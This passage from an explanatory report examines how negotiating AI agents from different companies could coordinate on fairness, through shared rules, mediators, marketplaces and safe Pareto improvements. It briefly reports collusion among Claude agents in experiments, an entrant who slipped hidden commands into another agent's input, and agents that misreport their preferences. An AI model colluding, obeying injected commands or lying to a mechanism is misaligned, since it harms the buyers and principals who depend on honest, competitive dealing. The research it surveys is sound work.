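Take the target that should give in to a threat only if it thinks the chance that the threat is real is above 0.2. Suppose targets have refused 20 similar threats, and the threateners carried out three of them. If the formula penalises the squared difference between the estimate and each result, counting 1 for a threat carried out and 0 for a bluff, the best estimate is 3/20, or 0.15. This is below 0.2, so the target would refuse. The threatener can work this out, so it makes no threat.

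Another reasonable formula might count only the last five cases. If threateners carried out their threats in two of those, the estimate would be 0.4, and the target would give in. But if the threatener used the last five cases and the target used all 20, the threatener would make the threat, the target would refuse, and the threatener would carry it out.

Once both agents use the same formula, neither gains by switching to another on its own. The two sides still prefer different formulas, since threateners would want one based on the five recent cases and targets would want one based on all 20. Companies should find it easier to agree on a formula before they know whether their agents will be threateners or targets.

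#### A shared welfare function

The companies could go further and agree on a welfare function for their agents to maximise jointly, how an agent should recognise a deviation, and how severely it should punish one. The rules on deviation matter as much as the welfare function, because the tit-for-tat agents in the coin game sometimes punished partners that were only following a different idea of fairness.

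Developers can't simply insert such a rule into most current systems, because a trained model's way of dividing gains may exist only implicitly in its learned behaviour. Torges therefore expects developers to coordinate on things they can control, such as rewards, training environments and limits on what agents may learn to do. If a system has a separate bargaining module, they could coordinate on that module alone.

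Companies would have to disclose a lot to check that their agents matched. They would also need to make sure the payoff figures were honest, because a company can gain by giving its own agent false ones. Which company benefits depends on the welfare function they choose.

#### A single joint system

Companies could avoid bargaining between agents by building one system together. Torges prefers this option for the most dangerous cases, because a joint system is harder to back out of and would reduce the pressure to race. The companies would still have to agree on whose goals the system should favour.

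Torges nevertheless expects many developers to choose separate but compatible systems. Finding a partner for either a joint system or compatible ones would take little effort, but negotiating the details could take a lot. A joint system would be harder to run, because two organisations would have to work as one. Torges finds no real case of organisations merging or building a single system just to solve a coordination problem. Countries worked together on Concorde and the CERN physics laboratory mainly because these were too expensive to build alone.

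For ordinary trade, compatible agents also make more sense than a joint system because each company wants an agent that represents it. A joint system setting the price of the machine part would need instructions on how to divide the 40, so the companies would have to bargain over that themselves.

### When companies are likely to agree

Torges compares three situations, using a game like the concert game. If one developer is clearly ahead and releases first, the others can see its choice and adapt. The leader gets its preferred outcome, and the others accept a smaller share because they would otherwise get nothing.

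If the developers release their agents at about the same time, theory does not predict whether they will coordinate. One developer could try to become the leader by publicly committing to a rule. But if both commit before hearing from each other, their limits may be incompatible, like those of Schelling's buyer and seller.

Repeated releases let companies correct mistakes. Two developers might adjust successive versions until their agents worked well together, even without understanding why the earlier ones had failed. But repetition also gives each side a reason to hold out for the outcome it prefers. In the asymmetric concert game, the Stravinsky fan earns 1 by going to Bach. Holding out for a round forfeits that 1, but if the Bach fan then switches to Stravinsky, the Stravinsky fan earns 1 more in every later round. The same is true of the Bach fan, with 2 in place of 1. When both expect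 many more rounds, each may hold out for several, since it would still come out ahead if the other then gave way.

Commercial negotiating agents are closest to this last case because developers update their models often. Each update is a chance to learn, but it can also break an arrangement that worked.

Governments or industry bodies could require developers to test each new system against existing ones. Later developers would then adapt to the first, but Torges warns that this could encourage companies to rush their releases to set the terms. A standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization could instead negotiate several rules at once, so that a company that gives way on one can gain on another.

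### Where shared rules become collusion

Torges points out that competition law may limit mergers and other forms of coordination between commercial developers, but leaves open what those limits are. The main prohibitions are Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Both bar competing sellers from agreeing on a price or on a formula that determines one.

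A buyer and a seller that agree to split the gains from their own trade are normally making an ordinary contract, but the same rule can limit competition when rival sellers adopt it. If two manufacturers can each supply the machine part for 60, competition between them could push the price down towards 60. If they agree that neither agent will accept less than half the surplus, the buyer pays 80. A competition authority would probably treat that agreement as price-fixing, even if the companies called it a fairness standard. Agreeing to punish any agent that undercut the others would make the arrangement look even more like a cartel.

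Rules that leave prices open are easier to defend as technical standards. They could cover message formats, how an agent marks an offer as binding, and when it must consult a person. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard is normally acceptable if anyone can help set it, the process is transparent, nobody has to comply, and access is available on fair terms. A rule on who makes the first offer, however, could systematically favour buyers or sellers, because the first price mentioned in the car negotiations strongly influenced the final one.

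Sharing information between competitors carries antitrust risk. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over its use of competing landlords' private data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software could no longer use such data to set current rents, and any private data used to train RealPage's models would have to be at least 12 months old. A method that makes estimates from public records would be safer than one that requires rival sellers to share their costs with each other.

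How the law would treat an agreement between model developers is less clear. Anthropic and OpenAI compete to sell models, not machine parts, so a shared rule for dividing surpluses would not set their own prices. But if many rival sellers used agents that followed the rule, those sellers' prices could rise. Lawyers call it "hub-and-spoke" collusion when competitors coordinate through a common supplier or customer. Whether the term fits here would probably depend on what the sellers knew about one another's agents and what they had agreed to.

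Collusion is a concern even when agents have no explicit instructions to collude. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports both coordination failures and collusion in experiments with groups of Claude agents. Making agents more compatible could reduce failed deals between buyers and sellers but also make it easier for rival sellers to coordinate.

### What developers do now

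In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how AI agents should negotiate. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the story, cites two people familiar with the company's thinking, who said Anthropic wanted to learn how lawyers advance a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. Anthropic declined to comment.

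A Chinese account, 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), adds that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another. The company was also considering how often an agent should consult its user and how to make it sceptical of other agents without being overly suspicious. Another idea was for the user to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it had to follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney.

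Such a document would clarify what an agent may do for its own client, but it would not make two clients' instructions compatible. Norms for dealing with other agents come closer to the common guidelines Torges proposes. If Anthropic alone adopts such norms, they will help Claude agents deal with one another, and other developers will have to decide whether to adapt.

Anthropic has already published some rules that other companies could adapt to. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, covers cases where Claude negotiates for one person against another person's agent, possibly another copy of Claude. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party but not represent that party's interests. It should be courteous to agents that are courteous in return, and it can be suspicious of clearly adversarial ones. It does not have to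 follow another agent's instructions, which should help against hidden commands like those one entrant used in the MIT competition.

These rules cover how agents behave but not how they divide the surplus, so two honest and polite Claude agents could still deadlock over price. Businesses that build on Claude can also change its default behaviour, within bounds that Anthropic sets, so two agents running on the same model may negotiate differently.

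A later experiment offers some evidence that agents gain little by ignoring the other side's interests. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees across six offices (201 people, according to Colliander) had Claude agents trade books for them. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half to see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the small Haiku model with the stronger Opus made about six times as much difference.

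Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their owners ranked lower so that everyone would get one, 凤凰网科技 reports. A norm of consideration would be fairly easy to sustain if agents gained so little by breaking it. Companies negotiating over large contracts could be much more tempted to break it. The experiment also used only Claude models, so it did not test agents trained by different companies.

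The experiment also revealed a problem that agreement between developers would not solve. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books in the same order as its owner only 61% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to this lack of information about owners' preferences rather than to how the agents traded.

According to Colliander, Anthropic has suggested that agents might need to be certified, as human brokers must pass licensing exams, and tested on whether they have understood their clients. A certification scheme could also test agents against partners from other developers. The legal and policy frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", as Anthropic wrote after its earlier marketplace experiment.

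## Can a marketplace or mediator do the coordinating?

Two companies that have never spoken can coordinate if both send their agents to the same marketplace. The marketplace can give the agents a shared signal, make moves on their behalf, set rules for exchanging offers, or calculate the terms of a deal. In all four cases, each company can accept the published rules on its own, so the developers don't need a private agreement.

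### A shared signal

The two friends could settle the symmetric concert game by flipping a coin they can both see, and a marketplace could flip it for them. More generally, a coordinator can draw a combination of actions at random, with odds that everyone knows, and privately tell each agent its own part. The result is still a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by ignoring its instruction.

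*Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (2026) gives the example of two drivers at a crossing. If both go, each loses 5. If only one goes, that driver gains 1 and the one who stops loses 1. A coordinator picks one driver at random to go and tells the other to stop. If the driver told to stop went anyway, they would lose 5 instead of 1, and if the driver told to go stopped, they would give up a gain, so both obey without enforcement. *Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria* (2026) applies the same idea to airlines in a queue, where each airline remains free to ignore the recommendation.

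The coordinator still has to choose how to weight the coin. In the asymmetric concert game, any weighting gives a correlated equilibrium, from always Bach to always Stravinsky, because a friend who ignores the result goes alone and gets nothing. The utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules each give a different weighting, and the friends would follow the coin under any of the three.

### A mediator that acts for both sides

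A mediator can also make the moves itself. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets each agent either act for itself or delegate to a mediator whose whole plan is public. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If the mediator cooperates for both agents when both delegate, but defects for an agent that delegates alone, an agent never does worse by delegating. A delegating agent gets 2 instead of at most 1 if the other also delegates, and if the other defects, it gets the same 1 it would get by defecting.

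The researchers tested six models in every combination on four social dilemmas. Each agent proposed a mediator, then voted for the proposals it approved of, and a random draw broke ties. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 without help, 0.70 with a mediator, and 0.80 with contracts that set payments between agents based on what each did.

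Weaker models benefited less from mediation. GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate, scored 0.24, while both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored above 0.85. In a simulation where users gradually switched to whichever models earned most, the average score with a mediator rose to 1.00. However, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to ignore the mediator and defect.

Social dilemmas have one obvious way to cooperate, so a mediator does not have to choose between rival ones. In the concert game, each friend's agent would probably propose a mediator that sends both friends to the concert its own friend prefers. If each agent approved only its own proposal, the random tie-break would give each side an equal chance. The losing side would still do better by delegating than by going to its preferred concert alone. Voting on mediators might therefore settle bargaining problems too, but Tewolde and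 colleagues did not test one.

### Influencing which agents companies deploy

In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (2026), Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that a mediator step in earlier, when companies choose their agents. They treat this choice as a game between the companies, much as Clifton does. The mediator can remove some of the options, pay companies to choose others, recommend a combination of agents, or control what the companies learn before choosing.

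In one example, two companies must choose a message format for their negotiating agents. The first has a powerful language model and prefers free text. The second has a weaker model, pays more to process text, and prefers structured messages.

| | Second company uses free text | Second company uses structured messages |
|---|---|---|
| First company uses free text | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| First company uses structured messages | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

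This is a bargaining problem like the concert games. In the equilibrium where both companies choose at random, they pick different formats just over half the time and earn about 1.8 in total, instead of 8.

The mediator can fix this by promising 8 to any company that chooses free text when the other chooses structured messages. Free text then becomes each company's best choice whatever the other does. Both choose it, so the mediator never has to pay, although the companies must believe that it would. The opposite promise would lead both to choose structured messages. To treat the companies equally, the mediator could toss a coin to decide which format to recommend, which would give each company an average of 4.

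Madmon and Tennenholtz also applied their approach to data from a benchmark in which 13 language models bargained with one another. They used each pair's average payoffs to calculate which models two self-interested companies would deploy. Without a mediator, one company would choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a total payoff of about 0.073. If the platform allowed only Google's Gemini models, excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash, the total would rise by 11.3%. Allowing Gemini 1.5 Flash as well would create a second equilibrium that is worse than having no mediator.

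A more flexible mediator would recommend pairs of models and give companies vouchers for following its recommendations. This would raise the total by 29.6%, or by about 20% after subtracting the cost of the vouchers.

These figures come from a payoff table, and no company or agent received a recommendation. The models are also several generations old. A real mediator would have to update the table with every major release by measuring how the new model bargained with all the others.

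### Rules for exchanging offers

Agents from different companies increasingly communicate through shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, standardises how an agent connects to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in April 2025, covers how agents find each other, exchange messages and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card" describing what it can do, and a signature on the card makes it harder to impersonate. More than 150 organisations had adopted A2A by 2026, according to Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*

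Neither protocol contains a rule for dividing a surplus. Two agents can send each other valid A2A messages, one insisting on 85 and the other on 75, until they run out of time.

Albayaydh and Zhao added negotiation rules that A2A messages can carry. An agent can make an offer, accept one, or reject one and leave. Offers must be numbered in order, and neither side can move the deadline. A program between the agents checks every message, returns any that break the rules, and flags offers that look like mistakes, such as one that is worse for the sender than its previous offer. Rules like these would stop an agent from mistaking an opening offer for a final bid.

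The researchers tested two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, in 30 negotiations per condition. The agents had to divide 100 units of each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as highly as the second, and the other had the opposite preferences. In the basic version of the task, the joint payoff is highest when each agent gets all of its preferred good, and splitting both goods evenly achieves 75% of that maximum.

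| Model and condition | Reached a deal | Share of best joint payoff, in completed deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free conversation | 90% | 75% | 10 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rules only | 100% | 76% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rules and checking | 100% | 78% | 8 points |
| Llama 4 Scout, free conversation | 93% | 76% | 9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout, rules only | 100% | 84% | 7 points |
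| Llama 4 Scout, rules and checking | 100% | 83% | 6 points |

The improvement in the number of deals is smaller than it looks. The researchers read the smaller model's three failed conversations and found that two had ended in agreements that their software had missed. Its true deal rate was about 97%, so the rules saved only one or two negotiations per model. Checking made results more consistent, but the agents still missed most of the benefit of trading one good for the other. The results also don't include negotiations between different models, where incompatible habits would matter most.

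The car negotiations that Cosentino and colleagues studied suggest that deciding who makes the first offer also affects who gains. A marketplace that makes this decision could reduce the advantage by choosing at random who goes first or by having both sides submit their opening prices at the same time.

### Calculating the agreement

A marketplace could ask each agent for its preferences and calculate a deal, instead of letting the agents haggle. For the machine part, it could ask the seller for its cost and the buyer for the part's value, then set the price halfway between. If both told the truth, the price would be 80.

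*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) presents a system for more complicated cases. It uses a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and refines it step by step, to propose a payoff for each side. During the last 25–40% of the steps, a correction pushes the proposal towards the Nash solution and away from any payoff below a side's disagreement point.

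They compared the product of the two sides' gains with the highest possible product. The Human campsite and item-division data in the table come from records of people bargaining over camping supplies and small sets of objects.

| Data | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial examples | 24% | 99% |
| Human campsite negotiations | 6% | 54% |
| Human item-division negotiations | 67% | 89% |

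A product of 54% means that each side would get about 74% of its gain under the Nash solution if both fell short equally. Every corrected proposal left both sides at least as well off as with no deal. By contrast, systems trained only to imitate the human campsite deals scored almost zero, because people often settled for deals far from the best available. However, the system produces only a pair of payoffs, so somebody still has to find a contract that delivers them.

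Two agents that accept this system's proposals can't clash over fairness, because the developers have already chosen the Nash rule for them. But the system needs information about each side's priorities and disagreement point, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that getting it may not be possible in adversarial settings.

### Will the agents tell the truth?

A company can gain by misleading such a system. Suppose the seller of the machine part falsely claims that another buyer has offered 80. The seller's disagreement point would appear to be a gain of 20 instead of zero, and the Nash rule would raise the price from 80 to 90. Lying can also bring back the original deadlock. If the seller reports a cost of 85 and the buyer reports a value of 75, a marketplace that splits the difference will not arrange a sale, because the reported cost exceeds the reported value.

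A marketplace can remove the reason to lie, for example by posting a fixed price, but Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that it will then lose some worthwhile sales.

Honesty is easier to encourage in some other settings. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which three bidders submitted secret bids and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is always a best strategy here, because a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. When it valued the item at 90, Llama 4 Scout bid 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. The bidder with the highest value still won every time, so a marketplace operator who checked only the winners would have missed this difference.

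Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested agents' honesty in markets such as hiring, where five applicants had to be matched with five employers. They used GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some trials, the agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds. In others, each applicant's agent submitted a ranked list and a central procedure made the matches.

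One such procedure, deferred acceptance, works as follows:

1. Each applicant applies to its first choice.
2. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others.
3. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and employers may drop an earlier applicant for a better one.
4. The matches become final when there are no more rejections.

If applicants are honest, the procedure produces a stable result, meaning no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their own matches. Its results were stable in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents negotiated freely with randomly assigned partners, the rate never rose above 60%. When applicants could choose whom to approach, it was usually below 70%, although it reached 99% or 100% in a few settings.

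Applicants cannot gain by lying under deferred acceptance, and the models almost always told the truth, more often than people did in a comparable experiment. But the models did not always identify when honesty was the best strategy. Top trading cycles is another procedure that never rewards lying, yet Gemini's agents typically submitted honest lists only 70% to 90% of the time under it. They were usually more honest under a modified version of deferred acceptance that sometimes does reward lying. Agents also lied slightly more often when the researchers described the same problem as a job market rather than as school or nursery admissions.

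Both models had access to everyone's preferences, which made useful lies easier to find. But only the applicants submitted lists, so the experiment did not test whether employers would be honest, and in a sale both the buyer and the seller have information they would want to hide.

### Whose idea of fairness?

A procedure that looks neutral can favour one side. Deferred acceptance picks the stable matching that applicants like best, so employers would do at least as well, and often better, if they made the offers instead.

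A mediator's designers can also choose among several defensible goals. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (Singh, 2026) describes a system that aims to give each side at least a reference share and to limit the gap between their payoffs. Compared with the Nash solution, it brought both sides much closer to their reference shares and reduced the total payoff by at most 3%. The side that would have received more under the Nash rule may still consider its own loss significant.

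Using a language model as the mediator still means choosing a norm for combining the parties' preferences. *Fair Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which language-model mediation could favour marginalised groups, while formal methods of combining preferences tended to maximise the total benefit. With a formal method, companies can at least see which norm they are accepting before they join.

### Why a company might stay away

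A marketplace can coordinate only the companies that use it, so each must expect to do at least as well there as elsewhere. Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in which only one of two companies can add a market-price tool that strengthens its bargaining position. With the tool available, each company earns 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the company that could have used it earns 3.85 and the other earns 4.62. The ban raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47 but gives the first company a reason to leave. The second company could pay the first 0.10 to stay, and both would still earn more than 3.90.

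Companies also have less reason to join if their agents already coordinate well without help. In the asymmetric concert game, friends who would otherwise choose at random would both gain from a mediator that followed any of the four bargaining rules. But two flexible agents already average 3 for the Bach fan and 1.5 for the Stravinsky fan. The Stravinsky fan would then refuse a utilitarian mediator, which would give them only 1, and the Bach fan would refuse an egalitarian one, which would give them only 2. A mediator that used the Nash rule would match what the flexible agents already get and save them only a few early misses, so even a small fee could make it not worth using.

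### Rival platforms

If several platforms adopt different rules, companies that disagree about the rules can still fail to coordinate by choosing different platforms. If one platform requires free text and another requires structured messages, the two companies in the message-format example could each join the platform they prefer and fail to trade. The same could happen with rules for dividing a surplus if sellers gathered on one platform and buyers on another.

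Platforms might find it easier than individual companies to agree on a common rule, because there are fewer of them and many serve both buyers and sellers. But a platform that earns its fees mainly from sellers has a reason to hold out for a rule that sellers like. If one platform dominated the market, its rule would become the standard, and companies that thought it unfair would have few other places to trade.

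## Can companies make failed negotiations less costly without agreeing on fairness?

Flexible agents, marketplaces and agreements between developers all aim to help agents reach a deal. Companies can also accept that some talks will fail and try to limit the harm when they do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers principals who trust their agents to bargain well but can't predict how. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as under the original instructions, however the agents would have bargained.

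An ordinary compromise can give both companies less than they expect to get by letting their agents negotiate. If the seller of the machine part expects its agent to get a price of 85, and the buyer expects its agent to get 75, each expects to gain 25. A settlement at 80 would give each only 20, so both companies would turn it down. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that even a company with modest expectations has a reason to claim high ones.

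### The demand game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each parliament lets a commission decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. Each pair of numbers gives the first country's payoff, then the second's.

| | Army, demand | Army, no demand | No army, demand | No army, no demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
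| Army, no demand | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, no demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country does better with an army whatever the other country does, so both commissions will raise one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war and each country gets −3. The parliaments don't know how likely war is.

The two parliaments can remove the danger of war without deciding who should get the desert. Each forbids its commission to raise an army and tells it to score a clash of unarmed demands as −3, although the clash is really worth 1 to each country. Both instructions apply only if the other parliament gives them too. The commissions then face the same four pairs of scores as two armed countries would. If the countries would have gone to war, they now get 1 each instead of −3. Otherwise their payoffs don't change.

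In symbols, Γ is the original game, Γˢ is the game under the new instructions, Π gives the outcome the agents reach, and *u* gives the principals' true payoffs. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if *u*(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ)) for every principal with certainty. The definition doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely each outcome is, but Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions to apply it:

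- Agents never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play.
- Agents play equivalent games in equivalent ways. Two games are equivalent if relabelling the options and rescaling each side's payoffs turns one into the other.

The second assumption is easier to doubt, because labels can create focal points. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating any context that affects play as extra information, separate from the options and payoffs, and they assume their own games have no such context. This is a practical concern for language models, since changing the wording altered how GPT models played the Cat and Dog game. Companies would have to test whether their agents treat the two versions of a negotiation alike.

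Sometimes one principal can make the change alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots each choose between two projects and share a resource that the second robot manages. The owners prefer different projects, though the robots work best when both choose the same one. The first robot gains by stealing the resource, so the second restricts access, which slows both down. The first owner can forbid theft and have its robot score each outcome as it would have scored the matching one with theft. The second robot then does better by allowing free access. The robots may still choose different projects, but both owners gain in every case. If both robots choose the first project, for example, the owners' payoffs rise from 2 and 4 to 3 and 5.

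### A default contract after an impasse

To see how this could work in business, suppose the buyer and seller of the machine part already have a disputed contract, and will go to court at a cost of 15 each if they can't agree on a new price. Each agent can insist on its own price or give way, and if both give way they settle at 80.

| | Buyer's agent gives way | Buyer's agent insists on 75 |
|---|---|---|
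| Seller's agent gives way | 20, 20 | 15, 25 |
| Seller's agent insists on 85 | 25, 15 | −15, −15 |

Before the talks, the companies sign a default contract for a small order that earns each company 5. The contract takes effect if the agents reach an impasse, and neither company may sue. Both companies have their agents bargain exactly as if an impasse still meant going to court. After an impasse, each company is 20 better off than it would have been in court, and neither loses anything if the agents reach a deal.

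This works only if the agents don't bargain harder when failure becomes less harmful. For example, in the equilibrium where both agents choose at random whether to insist, each insists one time in seven when an impasse means a loss of 15, but one time in three if the agents respond to the true value of the default contract.

| Arrangement | Chance of an impasse | Average payoff for each company |
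|---|---|---|
| Court after an impasse | 2% | 19.3 |
| Default contract, agents bargain as before | 2% | 19.7 |
| Default contract, agents bargain harder | 11% | 18.3 |

If the agents bargain harder, the default contract makes both companies worse off than the threat of a lawsuit did. Each company also has a reason to cheat. If the buyer's agent bargains as before but the seller's agent always insists, the seller averages 22.1 and the buyer 13.6, so a buyer that suspects the seller of planning this will refuse to sign.

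### Giving the agent something to lose

Surrogate goals are an attempt to meet this condition. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who faces death threats. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, he only makes a harmless sphere.

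The commissions' score of −3 for an unarmed clash serves the same purpose. In the machine part example, each company would train its agent to treat the default contract as a loss of 15. By its own scoring, the agent would lose as much from an impasse as before, so it would have no reason to insist more often.

According to Baumann, a surrogate goal should not interfere with an agent's other decisions. A seller's agent that dislikes small orders in general might turn down a good one from another customer, so it should dislike them only when they result from failed talks. Baumann also says the goal should leave threats as attractive to the other side as they were before. The other side may punish a change that makes threats less attractive, and it will make more threats if they become more attractive.

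Even a well-designed surrogate goal can fail if the company, rather than the agent, sets the price limits. The company knows that an impasse is really worth 5, so it may tell its agent to hold out for 90. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, distinguishes two tests for this problem:

- Participation independence means that an agent demands the same whether or not the other side takes part in the arrangement.
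- Foreknowledge independence means that it demands what it would have demanded had it known in advance that the other side would not take part.

An agent that always demands 60% passes the test of participation independence. It fails the test of foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 50% had it not expected failure to be less harmful. The Center has not settled whether an arrangement must pass both tests. Its agenda suggests that the order of decisions could matter, because an agent that gets its surrogate goal before choosing its demands would already have something to lose when it chooses.

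Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) propose a way to keep the real stakes intact. They add an option to Chicken in which the second driver concedes, leaving the first with 8 and the second with 0. A sensible second driver never chooses this option, but it produces a larger total payoff than any other outcome. The drivers agree to play a "token" version of the game on paper, then carry out the actions and payments they have assigned to the result.

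| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first driver dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second driver dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first driver dares on paper, for instance, the second concedes in the real game and the first pays the second 3. If both dare on paper, they randomise between a real crash and both swerving. Each original payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5, so nobody is worse off and the relative sizes of the incentives stay the same. The drivers therefore have no reason to play differently, even if they care about their true payoffs.

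The machine part sale has no spare surplus of this kind, because every agreed price already divides the full 40. For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld bring in an outsider. In the sale, each company could promise to pay an investor 20 whenever the default contract takes effect. An impasse would then leave each company with −15, as before. An investor who expected an impasse one time in 49 would pay each company up to about 0.4 in advance for that promise, and the companies would keep the money whether or not talks failed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that improvements using outsiders exist in essentially every game whose total payoff can vary. The investor must be willing to estimate how often talks will fail, but the two companies don't have to agree on an estimate.

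### Agents that can read one another's code

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) drops the assumption that principals have no idea how their agents will play. In a program game, each principal submits a computer program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action. Each principal picks the program it expects to do best given its beliefs about the other principal, and those beliefs may be wrong.

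In their example, two assistants schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both principals get nothing. If each principal thinks the other's program will probably yield to a firm demand, each submits a program that always picks that principal's favourite slot, so the programs choose different slots and no meeting takes place.

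DiGiovanni and colleagues' solution is a renegotiation program, which wraps around the program a principal would otherwise have submitted:

1. It checks whether the other side also submitted a renegotiation program. If not, it runs the original program.
2. If so, it works out what the two original programs would have done together.
3. If both sides name the same improvement on that outcome, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise it sticks with the original outcome.

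In the scheduling example, both programs could replace any mismatch with slot 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each principal expects to do at least as well with some renegotiation program as without one. The proof assumes that each principal is certain the other's program won't treat it worse merely for being willing to renegotiate. This assumption is a version of the condition on the default contract, because an agent that demands more from anyone who offers a fallback would violate both.

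The two sides may still choose different improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer identified as a general problem for safe Pareto improvements. Meeting in slot 1 and meeting in slot 2 are both better than missing the meeting, so the original dispute can return. In the sale, a default contract worth 8 to the seller and 2 to the buyer would be better for both than a lawsuit, but so would one worth 2 to the seller and 8 to the buyer.

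DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program announce a set of improvements it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. A rule known to both then picks an outcome from the overlap between the two sets. Under similar assumptions about beliefs, they prove that principals will be willing to use programs that together guarantee each side at least the payoff it would get in the Pareto-optimal outcome that is worst for it. This minimum is 1 for each side in the scheduling example. In the asymmetric concert game, it is 2 for the Bach fan and 1 for the Stravinsky fan.

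This guarantee can be weak. If the machine part can sell only at 75, 80 or 85, each company is sure of at least 15. If any price from 60 to 100 is possible, the lowest efficient payoff is zero, so the theorem rules out the loss of 15 but doesn't guarantee either company a share of the surplus. The default contract worth 5 would then give each company more than the theorem guarantees. It would also give each a reason to hold out, because it is worth more than complete surrender. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that principals don't always have an incentive to improve on the guaranteed minimum.

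Their results assume that both sides submit programs at the same time, read each other's code exactly and know all the payoffs. The Center on Long-Term Risk has also found a weakness in the set-based method. If a program offers its fallback unconditionally, the other side has little to lose by renegotiating aggressively. The Center expects a conditional offer to fix this but has not yet confirmed it formally.

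*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) covers the case where payoffs are private. In its model, agents can make disclosure of their private information conditional on a suitable commitment from the other side. For example, a seller's agent could reveal its cost of 60 only to a buyer's agent whose code ensures an equal split and a matching disclosure. Without the condition, the buyer could use the figure to push the price down to 60.

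They prove a folk theorem that gives sufficient conditions for agents that start with private information to reach efficient outcomes in equilibrium without a mediator. They also construct programs that reach these outcomes in approximate equilibrium, meaning no side could gain more than a tiny amount by switching programs. The result doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because their traders can misstate their costs and values, while here an agent can prove what it discloses. Like other folk theorems, it shows that good equilibria exist, but not that separately built agents will choose the same one.

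### Can the other side check?

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that principals can sustain any safe Pareto improvement in an equilibrium of a program game, as long as the agents' default play gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself. Each principal's program reads the other's code, follows the new instructions if the other program does too, and otherwise plays harshly. A principal therefore gains nothing by secretly keeping its army, because the other program would detect this and play harshly.

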